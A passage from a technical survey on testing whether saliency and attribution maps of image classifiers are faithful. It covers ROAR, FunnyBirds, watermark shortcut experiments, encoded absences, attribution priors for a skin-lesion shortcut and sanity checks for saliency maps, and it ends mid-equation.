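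When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs was right only 0.5 per cent of the time. Networks retrained on the damaged images reached 63.53 per cent, against 76.68 per cent on intact ones. Most of the accuracy lost without retraining was therefore due to the unfamiliar look of the images. Under ROAR, removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method) reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. This held on ImageNet, on food photographs and on the bird collection Birdsnap. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy maps, did far better.

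However, ROAR measures the accuracy of new networks, not the one that the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR's score therefore indicates how well a method finds the informative features of the dataset. Suppose a network recognises blackbirds only by the red patch, although the cattails in the photographs also identify them. If the patch is removed from every photograph, a new network can learn to use the cattails and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give a poor score to a map that correctly highlighted the patch. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can keep accuracy up, and they remove pixels in stages, hoping to see a sharp drop once the last redundant feature is gone.

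A map can also do well under ROAR without containing any information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two features, only the first of which determines the label. A map that always ranks the first feature highest, whichever feature the model uses, gets a perfect score because removing that feature leaves the retrained model nothing to learn the label from.

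On real images, the shape of the removed area greatly affects accuracy after retraining. Song and colleagues removed half of each image from CUB-200, the 2010 predecessor of CUB-200-2011. The retrained network reached 71 per cent accuracy when the removed pixels were randomly scattered, but only 28 per cent when they formed one random rectangle. The rectangle would therefore score much better as an explanation under ROAR, even though neither choice of pixels depends on the network.

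For the same reason, blurring a map tends to improve its score. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had earlier reported that smoothing its own maps improved their ROAR results. This may also explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

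Another remedy is to train a network on partly hidden images from the start, then explain and test that same network. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half the squares of each image blacked out at random, its LIME maps did beat random ones in the deletion test. However, results from a network trained this way may not carry over to one trained on ordinary images.

### FunnyBirds

FunnyBirds applies this idea to computer-drawn scenes, in which a bird part can be removed without leaving any filler behind. The program adds a beak (4 designs), eyes (3), feet (4), wings (6) and a tail (9) to the same neutral body, which allows 2,592 combinations. Hesse and colleagues chose 50 of these at random as their species and rendered 50,000 training and 500 test images with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4 per cent of the test birds correctly.

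The program deletes the beak by rendering the scene again without it. The pixels show whatever lies behind the beak, and the rest of the scene stays the same. Every complete bird has all five parts, so deleting the beak never produces a bird of a beakless species.

A beakless bird would still be unlike the training images if a network were trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed between zero and five randomly chosen parts from the birds in half of the training images. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training labels treat all of those species as equally correct. The researchers also checked that no network could identify birds with all five parts missing at a rate better than chance, so the backgrounds don't reveal the species.

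The reference for a part's importance is the drop in the class score when that part alone disappears. To compare a map with it, the evaluation program adds up the attributions inside each part's outline, slightly widened to include the edges. It counts a part as marked if its share of the total attribution exceeds a threshold. Six checks then give three scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | Check | A good map |
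|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Compare the marked parts with sets of parts that are enough to identify the species | covers at least one such set |
| Completeness | Delete all unmarked parts | leaves the prediction unchanged |
| Completeness | Delete all marked parts | changes the prediction |
| Completeness | Find parts and background objects whose deletion lowers the class score by less than 5 per cent | leaves them unmarked |
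| Correctness | Delete each part separately | ranks the parts in the order of the score drops |
| Contrastivity | Ask for maps of two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird | highlights the right pair for each species |

The correctness score needs some care. Its formula is

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n,$$

where $N$ is the number of test images and $\rho_n$ is the Spearman rank correlation, for image $n$, between the map's importance values and the drops in the class score. A score of 0.5 therefore means no correlation at all, and 0.6 means an average correlation of only 0.2. In the contrastivity check, too, random guessing would score about 0.5.

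### Which maps did best?

Hesse and colleagues scored 24 combinations of model and explanation method. The methods include RISE, which measures the effect of many random masks, and Chefer LRP, which traces a vision transformer's output back through its layers. Two of the models, BagNet and ProtoPNet, have built-in explanations. BagNet scores small image patches separately and adds up the scores, while ProtoPNet compares patches with stored examples from the training images.

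| Method and model | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Chefer LRP, vision transformer | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM, vision transformer | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients, VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
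| Integrated gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| RISE, vision transformer | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gradient times input, vision transformer | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

BagNet ranked first and ProtoPNet last among the combinations with all three scores. LIME's completeness was high, between 0.86 and 0.91, but it has no correctness or contrastivity score because the benchmark treats its maps as only dividing pixels into important and unimportant. Attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across layers, has no contrastivity score because its map is the same for every class.

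The same method can do well on one network and badly on another. Grad-CAM's maps distinguished between two species well for VGG16 but no better than chance for the vision transformer. Taking the absolute values of attributions, which discards their sign, lowered the contrastivity of integrated gradients from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50 and from 0.91 to 0.74 on the transformer. Hesse and colleagues suspect that negative attributions help to identify parts that don't belong to the species in question.

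Correctness was the weak point throughout. The best result, 0.79 for RISE on the transformer, corresponds to an average correlation of 0.58. Integrated gradients on ResNet-50 reached only 0.18, and ProtoPNet's correlation was −0.52. In addition, 26.3 per cent of the image patches ProtoPNet presented as evidence did not touch any of the five bird parts.

### Is the drop from deleting one part its importance?

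A low correctness score is evidence against a map only if the drop from deleting a part measures that part's importance. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that using this drop as the reference assumes the model processes each part separately, which a real network may not do.

Suppose a network's score for a species is

$$S = 6\max(\text{beak}, \text{eyes}) + 2\,\text{tail},$$

with each part counted as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The beak and the eyes are redundant, so deleting either one alone changes nothing. Deleting the tail lowers the score by 2. The benchmark would therefore rank the tail first. Shapley values divide the credit as 3 for the beak, 3 for the eyes and 2 for the tail, which puts the tail last. A map with these values would have a rank correlation of −1 with the reference on these three parts, and so the lowest possible correctness score, although it describes the network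 reasonably.

The design of the birds makes this kind of redundancy likely. With 50 species drawn at random from 2,592 combinations, about 86 per cent of birds would still match only one species without their tails, and about 96 per cent without their eyes. A perfect classifier would therefore usually stay certain when any single part is removed. Training on incomplete birds also encourages networks to recognise a species from whatever parts remain. The class score can still fall when the probability hardly changes, but this may have little to do with which parts the answer depends on.

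BagNet's success is consistent with this concern. Its class score is a sum over separate patches, so it comes closest to the assumption behind the reference, and Hesse and colleagues suggest that this structure may explain its high score. They leave open whether correctness is poor elsewhere because the maps are wrong or because one number per region is too simple a description of the networks. Checks that delete several parts at once are less exposed to this problem because they don't score each part separately.

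The 5 per cent rule has a different weakness, which is that a part could switch from important to unimportant without any change in the network's decisions. Adding the same constant to all class scores leaves every probability unchanged but changes the size of 5 per cent of a score.

### Newer tests

FunnyBirds remains in use. *Tell me why* (2025), which concerns classifiers built on large pretrained vision models, credits it with solving two problems of earlier evaluations. Deleting pixels made the images unlike the training data, and the location of a bird part was often just a point with a fixed-size box around it. *SIC* (2025) reports FunnyBirds scores for a network that classifies images by their similarity to stored examples. The network scored 0.97 for completeness and 0.72 for correctness, compared with 0.93 and 0.76 for BagNet.

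New map methods have not solved the correctness problem on ResNet-50. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on the ResNet-50 supplied with the benchmark and found correctness scores between 0.54 and 0.64, equivalent to average correlations between 0.08 and 0.28. Their own method scored highest, but it had an advantage. They gave it the five bird parts as its concepts, and it weights each concept by how much the probability falls when the corresponding region is blanked out, which is close to what the benchmark measures. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise uses the three networks supplied with FunnyBirds, so neither comparison extends the benchmark to newer classifiers.

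All six FunnyBirds checks use maps of complete birds. They use the images with deleted parts only to get predictions and class scores, so a method could do well even if its map of a beakless bird highlighted the empty space where the beak had been.

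## Does the map show it when a model decides by a cue's absence?

Zhou and colleagues' relabelling procedure forces a network to rely on an added mark. It also produces many images that the network can classify correctly only because the mark isn't there.

### Forcing a network to look for a mark

Zhou and colleagues relabelled photographs of two bird species as positive or negative by coin toss. They then altered every positive photograph, for instance by printing a watermark on it, and left the negative ones unchanged.

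A network that ignores the mark could still beat chance by luck if the test set were small. If its expected accuracy is at most $p^*$, its probability of getting a share $p$ or more of $N$ test images right is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

With $p^* = 0.5$ and 200 test images, the probability of reaching 95 per cent is below one in $10^{40}$.

Fully random labels also make it clear how much of the map the mark deserves. If the relabelling kept 75 per cent of the old labels, the birds themselves would remain useful. Zhou and colleagues treat this case with Shapley values, where the payoff is the accuracy the network would have with only some of the features. For a perfect network, that accuracy is 1 with the mark alone, at most 0.75 with the original photograph alone, and 0.5 with neither. If the photograph alone does reach 0.75, the mark's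 value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0.5)+(1-0.75)\big] = 0.375,$$

which is 75 per cent of the total gain of 0.5. With fully random labels, the same calculation gives the mark 100 per cent. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether this way of dividing the credit is reasonable, but with random labels the answer hardly depends on it.

They trained a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CUB-200-2011 and picked the four pairs of species that it confused most often: Brandt's and pelagic cormorants, long-tailed and pomarine jaegers, common and Forster's terns, and common ravens and fish crows. They collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr. The pairs are hard to tell apart. A ResNet-34 trained on all eight species classified only 40 of 100 fish crows correctly and labelled another 37 as ravens. The experiment imitates a situation in which a classifier seems superhuman at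 a difficult task until someone discovers that it exploits an accident in the data.

There are five kinds of alteration. The first blurs everything outside a circle, the second darkens the centre of the photograph, the third shifts the colours in a vertical stripe, and the fourth scatters random pixels over a vertical stripe. The fifth prints a watermark, "IMG" and four random digits, at a random spot inside a fixed rectangle. A missing watermark is the most like a missing wing patch, because it leaves no distinctive feature in its place. A photograph without the blur, however, has sharp surroundings, a visible feature that a map could mark.

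### What share of the map falls in the right region?

The joint effective region covers every place where an alteration is or could have been. For the watermark it is the whole rectangle, on clean photographs as well as marked ones. Zhou and colleagues score a map by its attribution percentage, the share of all attribution that falls inside a region $F$:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|},$$

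where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. A network with near-perfect accuracy relies almost entirely on the joint effective region, so a good map should score close to 100 per cent however large the region is. Because the formula uses absolute values, a map gets the same credit whether it counts the empty rectangle for or against the negative class.

The region must contain every trace of the cue, and Zhou and colleagues doubt that it does in the earlier dataset of dogs and birds. Cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole, so a network could still recognise the animal from the edge of the background.

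Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species and a random alteration. They computed maps only for the 70 networks whose accuracy exceeded 95 per cent, using plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None of the five methods consistently placed close to 100 per cent of its attribution in the relevant regions. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent in regions that covered, on average, 40 per cent of the image.

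A map of random values would score about 40 per cent on such regions, so SHAP's score was roughly halfway between those of a random map and a perfect one. Its success also depended strongly on the kind of alteration, which a user looking for an unknown artefact cannot know in advance. The networks' remaining errors do not explain the shortfall. Zhou and colleagues grant that other parts of the image may slightly affect a network with 95 per cent accuracy, but they put this effect at 5 per cent or less.

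They also tracked the maps during training. As a network's accuracy rises, it must be relying more on the alteration, so the attribution percentage should rise too. SHAP showed this most consistently for watermarks. For the other maps and alterations, the trend was slight or noisy. The maps therefore often failed to show even that a single network was relying more on one region.

### Why is an empty region harder to mark?

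In their final paper, Zhou and colleagues report that the maps often picked out a watermark better than they picked out the lack of one; the 2021 workshop version said "consistently". Their appendix plots the scores for marked and clean photographs separately but gives no average for either group, so the experiment supports the direction of the difference but not a specific size.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network probably learns to find the watermark and otherwise defaults to the negative answer. They add that methods such as LIME, which alter the image and measure how the output changes, can easily hide an existing watermark but can hardly construct one in an image without it.

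A small model shows what a default answer does to a map. Let $d$ be 1 if the rectangle contains a watermark and 0 if it does not, and let the two class scores be

$$S_{\text{pos}} = 10d, \qquad S_{\text{neg}} = 5.$$

A photograph with the watermark gets a positive score of 10 and a negative score of 5, while a clean one gets 0 and 5, so the network classifies both correctly. Hiding the watermark lowers the positive score from 10 to 0, and a map can easily show this. On the clean photograph, the negative score is 5 whatever the pixels are, so its gradient is zero everywhere. Hiding any part of that photograph leaves both scores unchanged.

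The correct gradient map of the negative score is therefore blank. In a real network, weak irregular values would probably fill it, and the attribution percentage would be calculated from them even though they mean nothing. If they were spread evenly, a rectangle covering 40 per cent of the image would get 40 per cent of the attribution, the same as in a random map. So a low percentage on a clean photograph does not prove that the method computed the wrong values. It may have correctly described a score that no pixel affects, when the user wanted to know why that score was higher than the other one. The user is misled either way, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that better methods are needed to convey absence.

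The choice of reference image matters here too. The version of SHAP in this experiment compares each photograph with all 200 photographs in the test set, about half of which carry the alteration. It can therefore assign importance to an empty rectangle for not containing a watermark, provided that the score responds to watermarks. Plain gradients use no reference images, and LIME replaces parts of the photograph only with a filler colour. This difference may be one reason why SHAP did better, but the experiment did not test this by varying the reference images.

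### How can a neuron respond to something that is missing?

Inside a network, a missing cue can count as evidence through what Hesse and colleagues, in *What is Missing?*, call an encoded absence. Formally, a neuron $z_j$ in layer $l$ encodes the absence of a concept in an image $x$ if

$$f_j^{(l)}([x, C=1]) < f_j^{(l)}([x, C=0]),$$

where $f_j^{(l)}$ is the neuron's activation and $C$ is 1 if the concept is in the image and 0 if it is not. A concept here is any family of image patterns that affect the neuron in the same way, and it need not have a name.

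Hesse and colleagues show that a network can build such a neuron from two parts. One is a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept. The other is a source of positive activation, without which the neuron would have nothing to lose. Suppose a neuron for crows receives a value $b$ for black plumage and a value $r$ for a red patch, each of them 0 or 1:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - r).$$

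The activation is 1 for a plain black bird and 0 for a black bird with a red patch. Without the plumage term, the formula would be $\mathrm{ReLU}(-r)$, which is 0 with or without the patch, so later layers could not distinguish the two cases. The positive term can also come from an average over the previous layer or from a constant bias. A bias gives the network a default answer that the unwanted feature can cancel, like the default that Zhou and colleagues suspect in their watermark networks.

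Animals also use this arrangement. Some neurons in a fruit fly's visual system respond to rightward motion and are inhibited by leftward motion. An approaching predator grows in the fly's view, producing motion in several directions at once. The inhibition lets the fly distinguish the predator from something that only moves right.

The definition is so broad that every feature with a negative weight in a linear model satisfies it, including features that almost never appear. If pasting a sailing boat into a picture lowers the blackbird score, the score encodes the absence of boats, although that absence is rarely useful evidence of a blackbird. Finding an encoded absence therefore does not show how much it contributes to ordinary decisions.

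### Why does an ordinary map leave it out?

Hesse and colleagues trained a network to tell whether an image contains a green pixel. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and black except for 8 to 12 pixels in red, blue or mixtures of the two. Class 1 images also have one green pixel. The network has only two layers with two channels each and no bias terms, so its weights are easy to read. The output for class 2, "no green pixel", has a positive weight on the channel that responds to red and blue and a negative weight on the one that responds to green. This output averages 0.22 for images without green and −0.11 for the same images after a green pixel is added.

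An integrated-gradients map of class 2 on a class 2 image marks only the red and blue pixels. The map is correct by the method's definition, because the baseline is a black image and the red and blue pixels account for the whole difference between the model's output on the black image and its output on this one. Hesse and colleagues still count this as a failure to reveal the role of green.

If the baseline were the same image with a green pixel added, the attribution at that pixel would average $0.22 - (-0.11) = 0.33$. But this attribution would appear wherever the user put the green pixel, and nearly all of the 1,024 positions would work equally well, so a map has no natural place to mark the absence of green.

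Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the map on a different image. An ordinary attribution map explains the score for class $t$ on an image of class $t$. Non-target attribution explains the same score on images from other classes:

$$\mathcal{A}(x^{(c \neq t)}, t, f),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is any attribution method that keeps the sign and $f$ is the network. In the example, this means asking for a class 2 map of an image that contains a green pixel. The green pixel then receives a negative attribution, because it lowers the score for "no green pixel".

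In the same step, the red and blue pixels had negative attributions for the class 1 output, "green pixel", and the weights confirm that these colours lower that output. The colours carry no information about the class, since their range is the same in both classes. They lower the output because training gave the two outputs mirrored weights. An encoded absence can therefore be a by-product of training rather than a useful cue.

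A second technique looks for the concept without starting from a particular image. Feature visualization usually searches for an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, either by adjusting the pixels step by step or by picking out patches of existing photographs. For a neuron that encodes an absence, such a search avoids the very concept in question. Hesse and colleagues instead look for the image that minimises the activation:

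$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x z_j(x).$$

They measure the activation before the ReLU step, which would set all suppressed values to zero. In the green-pixel network, the patch with the lowest activation for class 2 contains the green pixel. A standard counterfactual explanation, which swaps parts of two images until the network's answer changes, also finds the green pixel but does not show whether the network relies on its presence or absence.

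Both techniques describe how the network responds to a concept, and neither adds anything to the map of the image being explained. To see why the network answered "negative" for a clean photograph in the watermark experiment, the user would have to look at the map of a marked one. A user who doesn't suspect a watermark would have to search through all the other photographs to find it.

A complete search of a large collection takes a lot of computation. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it would mean computing a map for every class on images from all the others. To save time, Hesse and colleagues first find the ten patches that activate a channel least, then make maps only of the images they come from. The negative attributions in these images averaged 178.25, compared with 112.44 in randomly chosen images. The shortcut helps, but the figure for random images is still high, so a single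 negative region is weak evidence of an encoded absence. Hesse and colleagues accept that negative attributions alone do not guarantee one. They attribute the figure for random images partly to noise in integrated gradients and partly to suppressive features that random images also contain.

### Do ordinary image classifiers use absences?

Hesse and colleagues tested whether trained networks do this without encouragement, using three standard ImageNet classifiers: the convolutional networks VGG19 and ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For each channel in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch was random, one of those that activate the channel most, or one of the eight that activate it least. The random patches show how much of the effect comes merely from pasting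 something into the image.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the average activation by 0.30, and a least activating patch lowered it by 2.04. In ResNet-50, the drops were 0.02 and 0.15. Larger patches had a stronger effect, and patches of 64 by 64 pixels made the average activation negative in both networks.

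The transformer's response was much weaker, with drops of 0.04 and 0.10, and was measured differently. Its classification token, which the network uses to predict the class, hardly reacted to small patches. Hesse and colleagues therefore recorded the lowest activation among all the tokens, which captures the strongest local suppression anywhere in the image. This shows that some token responded to the patch, but it is poor evidence that the response affected the transformer's prediction.

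The drops in the convolutional networks satisfy the definition of an encoded absence, but a later layer might still make little use of them. A channel's activation here is an average over positions in the image, and the researchers chose the patches for their very low values, so pasting one in lowers the values at that spot and therefore the average.

Suppression was widespread. Activation differed significantly between a least activating patch and a random one in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. These counts don't measure how strong the suppression was. In ResNet-50, it was strongest in the first and last of the four blocks tested and much weaker in the middle two. Hesse and colleagues suggest that early layers may use the absence of simple patterns and late layers the absence of whole features, while the middle layers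 mostly build features from what is present.

An earlier method describes neurons with logical formulas that can contain "not". The concepts it marked with "not" lowered the neurons' activations no more than random patches did. The method looks for concepts that don't overlap with the areas where a neuron is active, but a neuron can be inactive next to a dog's snout without the snout suppressing it.

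Hesse and colleagues tested whether suppression changes a network's answers. They took every ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the channel that mattered most for the answer, and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the border. The answer changed in 84 per cent of the images, compared with 8 per cent when the patches were random. However, a patch that suppresses the right class may also show part of another animal, which would be direct evidence for a wrong class.

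They therefore repeated the test without letting any neuron's activation rise above its original value, so the patches could only suppress activations. The patches changed 8.2 per cent of the answers, compared with 3.5 per cent for random patches. This difference of 4.7 percentage points is far smaller than the 76 in the first version of the test, but it is the cleaner result because it measures suppression alone. Hesse and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they chose the patches for a single channel, and patches chosen for several channels might have a larger effect.

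The suppressing patches often show a similar class. One ResNet-50 channel that matters for border collies responded least to parts of Leonbergers, another large, long-haired breed. Hesse and colleagues point out that this could help when part of a dog is hidden. A border collie whose snout is partly covered is easier to recognise if nothing in the picture looks like a Leonberger. The absence of Leonberger features then makes up for the hidden snout, and an ordinary map of the collie could show neither absence. These examples are only illustrations, because Hesse and colleagues picked three consistent patches by hand from each set of eight, and the full sets for two of the channels contained several different concepts.

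Adding a concept to a photograph always covers something else, so all these tests only approximate the definition. Hesse and colleagues checked the approximation by comparing pasted patches with additions made in the same way as in the training images. In the green-pixel network, both lowered the "no green" output from 0.22 to −0.11. In a skin-lesion classifier, adding a coloured patch as in the training data lowered the malignant score from −0.06 to −0.73. Pasting one in lowered it to −0.98, which exaggerates the effect by about a third.

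### Removing a shortcut from a skin-lesion classifier

The skin-lesion classifier shows what can go wrong if researchers consider only the features present in an image. In ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, colourful patches often appear beside benign lesions. A network can learn to treat such a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. The patch is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the class. Hesse and colleagues made the shortcut perfectly predictive in training by adding an artificial patch to every benign image and no malignant ones.

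One known remedy is an attribution prior, an extra term in the training loss that penalises attribution in a region the network ought to ignore. The usual version penalises the patch's attribution to the correct class, which is always "benign" here because only benign images have patches. Hesse and colleagues add a second penalty for the patch's attribution to the malignant score on the same images. With $t$ for the benign label, $t'$ for the malignant one and $P(x)$ for a mask of the patch, the loss becomes

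$$\mathcal{L} = \text{BCE}(x,t,f) + \lambda\left(\frac{|\mathcal{A}(x,t,f)P(x)|}{|P(x)|+10^{-5}} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}(x,t',f)P(x)|}{|P(x)|+10^{-5}}\right).$$

BCE is the ordinary classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalties. The usual version has only one penalty, so it is given twice the weight to make the comparison fair.

The second penalty is needed because the network's answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. A patch can favour "benign" by raising the benign score or by lowering the malignant one. A penalty on the first effect alone still lets the network learn the second, and a network that does so treats a missing patch as evidence of cancer.

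The researchers tested each network on benign and malignant lesions with and without the patch. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on benign score | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Penalty on both scores | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

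Without a penalty, the network's answers depended almost entirely on the patch. Removing it from the benign images cut accuracy from 100 to 4 per cent. The usual penalty removed much of this dependence, but the network still classified most malignant lesions as benign once they had a patch beside them. When the bias was inverted so that only malignant images had patches, average accuracy was 2 per cent without a penalty, 41 per cent with the usual one and 59 per cent with both penalties.

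The attribution maps showed little sign of the remaining problem. On validation images with the same bias as the training data, the patch received 40 per cent of the attribution in the network without a penalty, 8 per cent with the usual penalty and 7 per cent with both. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch was 17 per cent with the usual penalty and 43 per cent with both, although the attribution percentages suggested that these two networks were about equally free of the shortcut. A non-target map did show the difference. With the usual penalty, the malignant map of a benign image with a patch gave the patch a clearly negative attribution.

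On images without patches, the network with both penalties averaged 0.81, the same as a network trained on unbiased images. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias, but the results on the inverted images don't support so strong a conclusion. A network that ignored the patches would be equally accurate wherever they appeared, but this one scored 0.89 with the training bias and 0.59 with the inverted one. It still misclassified more than half of the malignant lesions that had a patch.

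Further trials gave similar results, though the size of the benefit varied. When only half of the training images carried the bias, all three networks scored 0.82 or 0.83 on images without patches, so a conventional test would have shown almost no difference between them. With the bias inverted, they scored 0.41, 0.46 and 0.64. For a vision transformer trained with the full bias, the inverted scores were 0.16, 0.56 and 0.60, so the second penalty helped much less in that case.

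The second penalty roughly doubled the computation, and would require even more for problems with more classes. Hesse and colleagues chose how strong to make the penalties by testing performance on unbiased images, which a hospital with biased records may not have. Both penalties also need a mask of the patch in every affected training image, so they can only remove a shortcut that someone has already found.

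## Do maps highlight evidence where there is none?

Even SHAP, the best method in the watermark experiment, put an average of 31 per cent of its attribution on parts of the photographs that the networks hardly used. Such highlights can mislead as badly as missed evidence, because a viewer may invent a reason for a bright spot. A tester can look for them by removing the cue from the image, or by keeping the image unchanged and erasing what the network has learned.

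### Destroying what the network learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took the second approach with two tests. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and made a new map of the same image at each stage. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. A map that depends on what the network learned should change in both tests.

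They used an ImageNet classifier for the weight test and smaller networks, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing, for both.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map broke up into separate patches |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
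| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the map still marked most of the digit |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the backward pass. Its maps look sharp and convincing, but they stayed the same when the network's weights were randomized. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map.

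Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. On a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been given random weights. The original and new maps ranked the pixels similarly when the comparison ignored the signs of the pixel values, but with signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

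This happens because the gradient is multiplied by the input. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so they are always zero in the map. The white pixels are 1, so a random gradient of 0.3 or −0.3 stays in the map unchanged. The digit is therefore visible whatever the network has learned, and only the signs show that the gradients are random.

Guided backpropagation maps resemble the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues show how an untrained network can produce these edges. In a network with a single convolutional layer, a pixel's gradient depends only on the pattern of active units around it. This pattern stays constant across an area of even colour and changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

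The weight test is easy to pass, since even a method that drew a new random pattern for every set of weights would pass it. The result also depends on the similarity measure. Grad-CAM passed overall, but on one measure of visual structure, its maps for the ImageNet classifier stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation did.

### Was the test fair to guided backpropagation?

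Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounded the weight test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a random network may respond to the digit too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method described both networks correctly. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, could have the same effect.

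They therefore designed tasks in which training should change the correct map. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99 per cent accuracy. In a second task, each image combined two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, an untrained network's maps marked both photographs, while the trained network's maps marked only the espresso.

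These results refute the general claim that guided backpropagation maps do not depend on the model. But on ordinary images, the maps did look the same for a trained network and a random one, so one of these maps alone can't show whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also accept the tests' premise that a method independent of the model is useless for finding faults in it.

Their own evidence is limited to two methods and the weight test. It consists of example maps for the reader to compare by eye, the kind of judgement Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. However, the label test may have a similar flaw. A network that has memorised random labels must still use the pen strokes to tell one handwritten digit from another, so a map that marks them may be correct.

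### BlockMNIST

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found that on a dataset called BlockMNIST, plain gradients highlight an irrelevant object, contrary to what the espresso example suggests. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other, the null block, contains a square patch with two diagonals, whatever the label. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

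The networks classified 99.99 per cent of the test images correctly. Blacking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, which shows, without relying on any map, that the block is not evidence for the answer. Yet the gradient maps of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both the null block and the digit. The maps of robust networks, which are trained on images altered within a set limit to cause as much error as possible, highlighted only the digit.

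Shah and colleagues attribute the false marks to feature leakage, in which a map highlights places where other images in the dataset have their evidence. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top, so no evidence from other images could leak into the lower block. As predicted, the maps highlighted the digit and not the patch below it.

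They also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified dataset. Each input is a row of $d$ blocks. One block from the first half, chosen at random, carries a signal whose sign gives the label, and all the others contain only faint noise. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they show that there is a classifier with the largest possible safety margin between the two classes whose gradient in block $j$ has the length

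$$\|\nabla_j\| = \begin{cases} c > 0 & \text{if } j \le d/2,\\ 0 & \text{if } j > d/2. \end{cases}$$

The gradient is therefore equally strong at every block that could contain the signal, and doesn't identify the one that does. The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, but a trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way on inputs of ten numbers, giving equal weight to all five positions where the signal could appear.

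A score with the same gradients shows why these marks are not miscalculated:

$$S = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5,$$

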